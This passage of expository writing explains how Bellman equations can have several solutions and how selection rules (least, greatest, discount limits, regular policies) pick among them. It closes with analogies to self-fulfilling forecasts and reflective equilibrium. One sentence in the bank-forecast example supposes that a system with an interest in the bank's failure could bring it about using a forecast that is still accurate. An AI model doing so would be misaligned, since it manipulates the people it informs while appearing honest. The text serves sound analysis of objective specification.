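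A problem that fails the test may still have a single solution. In one of Lee and Lim's examples, the features are 1 and −2 and all rewards are 0. Each step multiplies θ by 0.397 if θ is positive and by −1.304 if it is negative. But a negative θ becomes positive after one step and then shrinks towards 0, the only solution.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, use the condition that each diagonal entry of a related matrix is negative and outweighs the rest of its row in absolute value. If the data come from a fixed policy, this condition guarantees exactly one solution. In the example the matrix is again a single number, −0.31 when the agent prefers the first action and 0.68 when it prefers the second. The condition fails because the second value is positive.

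Different data can fix the example. If more than two thirds of the data come from the second action, the one the agent should take, both numbers are negative. With rewards of −0.8 and 0.2, the only solution is then the true one, θ = 1.

Another remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty term ηθ that pulls θ towards 0. Lim and Lee prove that a large enough η always makes their condition hold. In the example, η must be above 0.68. But with η = 1 and the original data, the penalty removes the solution with the right preference, and the only one left is θ = −0.52, where the agent still prefers the wrong action. Lim and Lee also report that a problem can satisfy their condition and still have a solution that leads to a suboptimal policy.

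Even if the solution is unique, an algorithm may not find it. In two of Lee and Lim's examples, θ = 0 is the only solution. In the first, repeatedly applying the operator and the replacement step multiplies θ by about −4 each time, moving it away from 0. Averaged Q-learning, which generally moves θ gradually, reaches 0 in one step. In the second, the repeated procedure converges, but Q-learning multiplies θ by −4 because its step size is too large.

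The guarantees weaken if the agent collects its own data, because its estimates then affect which actions appear in the data. If the agent's behaviour changes continuously with θ, Lim and Lee's condition still guarantees a solution, but their theorem does not show that it is the only one. If the behaviour can change abruptly, there may be no solution. Lim and Lee report that this can happen with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

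An example in which only immediate rewards count shows why. The estimates are still θ and 2θ, the discount factor is 0, and ε is 0.1, so the agent takes the action that looks better 95 percent of the time. The first action has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of −1. If θ is negative, the first action looks better, the agent mostly receives 1, and the best fit to its data is θ = 0.74. If θ is positive, the second action looks better, the agent mostly receives −1, and the best fit is θ = −0.48. So no θ is the best fit to the data the agent collects when it uses that θ.

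If we swap the rewards, the data collected under either sign of θ produce an estimate with the same sign, so θ can be 0.48 or −0.74. Either version has exactly one solution if ε is above 2/3, because the data then depend much less on which action looks better. A softmax policy also gives the first version a solution, since its probabilities change continuously with θ. With β = 10, θ is about −0.05 and the agent takes the second action 37 percent of the time.

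## Choosing among several fixed points

If a recursive equation has several solutions, an agent that acts on it will use one of them, even if nobody chose which. Earlier sections used several rules for choosing one, including the least solution, the greatest solution and the limit as discounting disappears. These rules can select different solutions even for an agent with one state and two actions.

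### A cycle that costs nothing

The agent can stop at a cost of 1, or go round a circle at no cost and face the same choice again. This is the agent that could wait for free or pay 1 and finish, and its circle is a very small end component. Its lowest total cost satisfies

J = min(1, J)

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) studies the equation J = min(b, a + J), where b is the cost of stopping and a is the cost of going around the loop once. With b = 1 and a = 0, every number up to 1 is a solution. Neither cost is negative, so the agent's total cost cannot be negative, which leaves the numbers from 0 to 1.

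| Rule | Answer | Treatment of endless circling |
|---|---|---|
| Least solution | 0 | allowed, at no cost |
| Greatest solution | 1 | not allowed |
| Lowest cost over n steps, as n grows | 0 | an agent still circling at the end owes nothing |
| Limit as the discount factor approaches 1 | 0 | a cost postponed forever disappears |
| Limit as a small charge per circle vanishes | 1 | infinitely expensive |
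| Best policy among those that stop | 1 | not allowed |
| Value iteration from J₀ | the smaller of 1 and J₀ | an agent still circling at the end owes J₀ |

The equation relates each state's value only to values one step ahead, so it includes no penalty for circling forever. Each rule for choosing a fixed point adds such a penalty, and the rules give different answers because their penalties differ.

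With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation becomes J = min(1, γJ). Its only non-negative solution is 0, because a positive J would exceed γJ. With a charge δ for each circle, the equation becomes J = min(1, δ + J), whose only solution is 1, because J can never equal δ + J. These solutions stay at 0 and 1 however close γ is to 1 and δ is to 0.

If we make both changes at once, the solution is the smaller of 1 and δ/(1 − γ), where δ/(1 − γ) is the discounted cost of circling forever. The solution is 0.3 when γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.0003, and also when γ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.00003. By shrinking δ in proportion to 1 − γ, we can make the limit any number from 0 to 1. Taking the limit of nearby problems that have one solution therefore requires us to specify which nearby problems to use.

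Value iteration applies the operator repeatedly to a starting value J₀, which acts as a penalty for an agent that has not stopped when the calculation reaches its horizon. If the penalty is 0.3, the agent does best by circling until the horizon and incurring the penalty, however distant the horizon is. The penalty does not shrink with distance because there is no discounting here.

Discounting shrinks postponed rewards, which is why the agent with the button pressed it. Discounting also shrinks postponed costs, so here it makes the agent circle. Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, warns against approximating an undiscounted problem with a discount factor close to 1, since the agent may repeat a low-cost cycle to postpone a high-cost path that it cannot avoid. Suppose each circle costs 0.001, stopping costs 1, and γ is 0.99. Circling forever has a discounted cost of 0.1, so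 the agent never stops, although its undiscounted cost grows without limit. Stopping has the lower discounted cost only when γ exceeds 0.999.

The rules agree more often when stopping is attractive. If stopping gives a reward of 1, or equivalently a cost of −1, the equation is J = min(−1, J). The value is −1 under the greatest solution, the finite horizons, both limits, the best policy that stops, and value iteration from 0 or above. Only the rule "take the least" fails, because the solutions have no lower bound.

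### The smallest and the largest solution

In the circle problem, the smallest non-negative solution is the lowest cost over all policies, and the largest is the lowest cost over policies that stop. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, proves that this holds in any problem that meets three conditions:

- Every action has a definite result, with no chance involved.
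- No cost is negative.
- There is a destination that the agent never leaves and where it pays nothing.

The theorem compares solutions with values from 0 to ∞ that are 0 at the destination. There can be infinitely many states and actions.

No solution J lies above this range. Because J is a minimum over actions, its value at each point of a path is at most the cost of the next step plus its value at the next point. J is 0 at the destination, so adding these inequalities along any path that arrives there shows that J at the start is at most the path's total cost. J therefore cannot exceed the lowest cost of arriving.

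The lower end follows from the earlier argument about minimum costs. A policy that always takes an action attaining the minimum costs at most J in total, so J cannot be below the lowest cost over all policies. If no action attains the minimum, the agent can choose actions close enough to it that the total error is as small as we like.

The two ends coincide when the agent can do just as well if it is required to arrive, as in a finite road network where every cycle has a positive length and every place has a route to the destination. When the ends differ, there may be no solutions, finitely many or infinitely many between them.

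One of Bertsekas's examples shows that the answer can depend on what counts as arriving. With illustrative numbers, an agent at distance x from the destination can jump there at a cost of 1 or pay x to halve its distance. If it halves forever, it pays x + x/2 + x/4 + ... = 2x and gets as close as it likes, but never arrives. The lowest cost over all policies is therefore the smaller of 1 and 2x, while the lowest cost of arriving is 1 from every distance. For every L from 0 to 1, the equation also has the solution

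J(x) = min(1, 2x + L) for x above 0

Here L acts as a penalty due at the end of the halving, which the agent never incurs because the halving never ends. L should be 0 if getting ever closer is good enough, and 1 if the agent has to arrive.

*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* extends the theorem to problems involving chance. It calls a policy proper at a state if its cost from there is finite and it reaches the destination in a finite expected number of steps. The lowest cost over all policies is still the smallest non-negative solution. The proof that the lowest cost over proper policies is the largest solution assumes that costs are bounded and that a single policy keeps the expected number of steps below a common limit from every state where some policy is proper. The comparison covers only solutions that are bounded on those states.

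The last restriction matters even if the agent has no choices. In the endless chain of positions where the process had a 0.1 probability of stopping at every step, the true value was 0 everywhere, but the equation also had unbounded solutions.

If some costs are negative, the lowest cost over all policies may not solve the equation. For finitely many states, Bertsekas and Yu prove that the lowest cost over terminating policies does solve it, and that no other finite solution lies at or above it. They also prove that adding a small positive constant to the cost of every step, then letting that constant shrink to zero, leads to this solution. They assume that some policy is certain to terminate from every state, that the lowest cost over all policies is finite, and that the actions are finite in number or satisfy a continuity condition. The method favors terminating policies because the constant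 adds a finite expected amount to their total cost, but an infinite amount to the cost of any other policy from at least one state.

Choosing a value does not always determine what the agent does. In an example from *Proper Policies*, an agent picks a number u from 0 to 1 and incurs a cost of u. It moves to the destination if u is positive and otherwise stays where it is. It can arrive at any positive cost, however small, so the infimum of the cost is 0 whether or not it has to arrive. But only u = 0 costs exactly 0, so the only optimal policy never arrives.

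### Regular policies

Some problems have no destination that the agent can reach in finitely many steps. For these problems, *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) replaces termination with a more general property, regularity. A policy is regular with respect to a set S of candidate value functions if iteration with the policy's own operator converges to the policy's actual cost from every starting point in S.

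In the circle problem, let S be the set of all real numbers. The operator for stopping returns 1, the correct cost of stopping, for every input, so stopping is regular. The operator for circling returns its input unchanged, so applying it repeatedly gives the correct cost of 0 only if the starting value is 0. Circling is therefore not regular.

Bertsekas then considers the lowest cost over regular policies. If this function solves the Bellman equation, no other solution lies between it and any member of S, and value iteration started between them converges to it. This explains why value iteration from 1 or more always converges to 1 in the circle problem.

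His main example is a control problem. With illustrative numbers, a machine's deviation x from its target doubles at each step unless a controller applies a correction u, so the next deviation is 2x + u. The correction costs u², and the deviation itself costs nothing. If the total cost has the form Px², the Bellman equation reduces to

P = 4P/(P + 1)

which has the solutions 0 and 3. The first belongs to a controller that never corrects anything, which is the cheapest policy. The second belongs to the cheapest linear policy that brings the deviation back to 0. It applies u = −1.5x, which halves the deviation at each step. From a deviation of 1, the corrections cost 2.25, then a quarter of that, and so on, for a total of 3.

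Let S be the set of functions Px² with P at least 0. The linear policies that bring the deviation back to 0 are regular with respect to S, because any initial error in the estimated cost shrinks to 0 along with the deviation. Iteration from P = 0 stays at 0, but iteration from P = 0.01 reaches about 2.95 after seven rounds and converges to 3.

Discounting does not remove the second solution. With a discount factor of 0.9, P can be 0 or about 2.89. The uniqueness result for discounting does not apply here because it required bounded values, and Px² grows without limit as the deviation grows.

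Whether a policy is regular depends on S. If S contained only the number 0, circling would be regular too, and the lowest cost over regular policies would be 0. The choice of S therefore determines which fixed point is selected. Bertsekas remarks in his book that a suitable set is usually fairly evident in practice. It is evident in the control problem because engineers know that they want the machine near its target, even though they left this out of the costs. If the people who wrote an objective disagree about endless delay, the theory can describe the consequences of each choice of S but cannot settle the disagreement.

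### What can go wrong if nobody chooses

A program may find a different solution from the one a proof covers. Suppose engineers prove that the controller based on P = 3 keeps the machine near its target, and a program then calculates P by iterating from 0. The program returns 0, and the resulting controller does nothing, so a deviation of 1 grows to 1,024 in ten steps. The proof is correct, and substituting 0 into the equation would not reveal the problem, because 0 is also an exact solution.

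Starting value iteration above the true cost can just as easily give a wrong answer, although Bertsekas and Yu note that engineers usually do better to start above it than below. In the circle problem, the agent's true lowest cost is 0 if it may circle forever. Any start above 0 then gives too high an answer, and a start at 1 or more gives 1.

Ties cause similar trouble for policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the cost of a policy and switching to a policy that is greedy for that cost. If the current policy is to stop, at a cost of 1, circling once and then stopping also costs 1. Because of this tie, the method may keep the policy of stopping, although endless circling would cost 0. If stopping instead has a cost of −1, the tie can make the method alternate between stopping and circling forever.

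Bertsekas and Yu break such ties by adding a small amount to the cost of every step and reducing that amount as the method proceeds. If the added amount is 0.01, the policy of stopping costs 1.01. The method uses this figure as the estimated future cost when it compares actions, so circling appears to cost 1.01 and stopping 1, and the method selects stopping. This makes the method reliable, but it also commits the designer to the best policy that stops.

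Two agents with the same specification may act differently. Suppose two delivery robots can each take a toll road to the destination for 0.4 or enter the circle, whose cost J satisfies J = min(1, J). A robot that uses J = 1 takes the toll road, while one that uses J = 0 enters the circle and never delivers anything. Each has solved the equation correctly and acts greedily on its solution, so an inspector who has only the specification cannot tell which one is faulty.

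Small changes in a problem can also make the answer jump. If each circle costs 0.001, the lowest total cost over all policies is 1. If each circle costs 0, the lowest total is 0. If each circle costs −0.001, the agent can lower its total without limit by circling, and the equation has no finite solution. A rounding error in the cost of a circle could therefore completely change both the value and the agent's behaviour. Requiring the agent to stop removes the jump from 1 to 0, since the best policy that stops costs 1 whether each circle costs 0.001 or 0.

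Predictions that affect what they predict raise a further difficulty. Suppose a system publishes a forecast of the share p of customers who will keep their money in a bank. Customers read the forecast, and the share that actually stays is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 would each be exactly right, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should publish, as with the program that repeats the oracle's answer about itself.

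The bank's survival then depends on how the system picks its forecast. If the system starts with a guess and repeatedly revises it in light of the expected response, a first guess of 0.6 leads towards 1 and a first guess of 0.4 leads towards 0. Forecasts of 1 and 0 would both get full marks for accuracy. A system with some interest in the bank's failure could therefore cause it without publishing a false forecast.

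Valuations can work in the same way. If an investor's estimate of a company's worth determines how much money the company can raise, a low estimate and a high one may both prove correct. In such cases, the facts permit several solutions until the system acts on one of them. In the circle problem, by contrast, one fact about the task, whether the agent must stop, settles which solution is right.

### Several stable outcomes of reflection

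A person may revise her values by comparing her principles with her judgements about particular cases, adjusting both, and repeating this until nothing changes. The philosopher John Rawls called the result a reflective equilibrium. It is a fixed point of the operator that turns her present values into those she would hold after one more round of reflection. If an agent's objective is to do what she would want after reflection, the objective's meaning depends on how many such fixed points there are.

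Suppose the only open question is how much weight w she gives to future generations when their interests conflict with those of people alive today. Let each round of reflection change w to 3w² − 2w³, the formula from the bank example. After eight rounds, her weight rises above 0.99 if she starts at 0.55 and falls below 0.01 if she starts at 0.45. The weights 0 and 1 are stable fixed points. 0.5 is also a fixed point, but any slight deviation from it grows with each round.

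The order in which she hears arguments can also matter. Suppose that before these rounds, one argument adds 0.1 to her weight and another doubles its distance from 0.5. Starting from 0.42, she reaches 0.54 if she hears them in that order and 0.44 if she hears them in reverse. Further reflection then takes her to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

One response is to make the selection rule part of the objective. "What she would want after reflection" presumably means reflection that starts from her own values and follows a procedure she accepts. Specifying the starting point and the procedure makes the outcome the limit of a definite process, so the other fixed points no longer matter. Adding "the agent must stop" to the circle problem has the same effect.

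On this view, having several fixed points can even be an advantage. The earlier rule that moved an agent's weight on safety halfway towards 0.8 had a single fixed point, and it led every agent there regardless of its starting values. If people with different values may end up in different places, reflection must have more than one stable outcome.

Details she has no opinion about may decide the result. In the example, the order of two arguments determines whether future generations count for everything or nothing, though she probably doesn't care which argument she hears first. The objective then has a definite meaning, but it is hard to see why she should defer to that meaning.

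This supports the opposing view, that any selection rule is an arbitrary addition. Taking the least or the greatest solution does not help, because the least outcome becomes the greatest if we record the weight on the present instead of the weight on the future, even though her values have not changed. Costs and rewards had the same symmetry, but there a sum over actual payments determined which solution was correct, and here there is no such sum. The economists who favoured the greatest recursive utility could at least compare the candidates on one scale, whereas each set of values has its own scale.

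Judging the outcomes from the standpoint of each one fails for a similar reason, since a person at either w = 1 or w = 0 would prefer to stay there. She could also reflect on which selection rule to adopt, but that reflection may have several stable outcomes too. Heitzig and Potham's conjecture about following one solution continuously from random behaviour would avoid these comparisons, but someone would still have to justify the starting point and the path.

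An agent that acts on her reflected values must act on some version of them, even if every rule for choosing one is arbitrary. If the designers give no rule, the program's starting guess or its way of breaking ties will determine which version it uses. People can inspect and dispute a written rule more easily than a choice left to these details of the program.

A third position is that no selection is needed if all the outcomes are acceptable or imply the same action. In the circle problem, if the toll road costs 1.2, entering the circle is cheaper under every solution from 0 to 1, so a robot can decide without knowing which solution is right. If the toll road costs 0.4, the decision depends on the solution. An agent could likewise act on a person's behalf only when all her stable outcomes imply the same action, and otherwise leave the decision to her.

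This helps more when the outcomes have more in common. If w could be 0 or 1, the agent could adopt only plans that harm neither people alive today nor future generations. It would have to reject a plan that benefited people alive today by 10 and harmed future generations by 1, as well as one that benefited people alive today by 1 and harmed future generations by 10. The agent would leave many decisions open, and leaving things as they are also favours some people over others.

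Outcomes that are acceptable separately can also be bad in combination. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both fine, but only if everyone drives on the same side. If one agent uses w = 1 and so saves resources for future generations, while another uses w = 0 and so spends them on the present, the result may be worse by either standard than if both had used the same weight.

Finally, stability doesn't make an outcome acceptable. If a person comes to value never questioning her values, she will not change them again, so her values are a fixed point of any process that lets her decide whether to continue. Excluding this outcome requires a standard that does not come from the fixed-point equation. That standard is itself a selection rule, though it may leave several outcomes to choose from.
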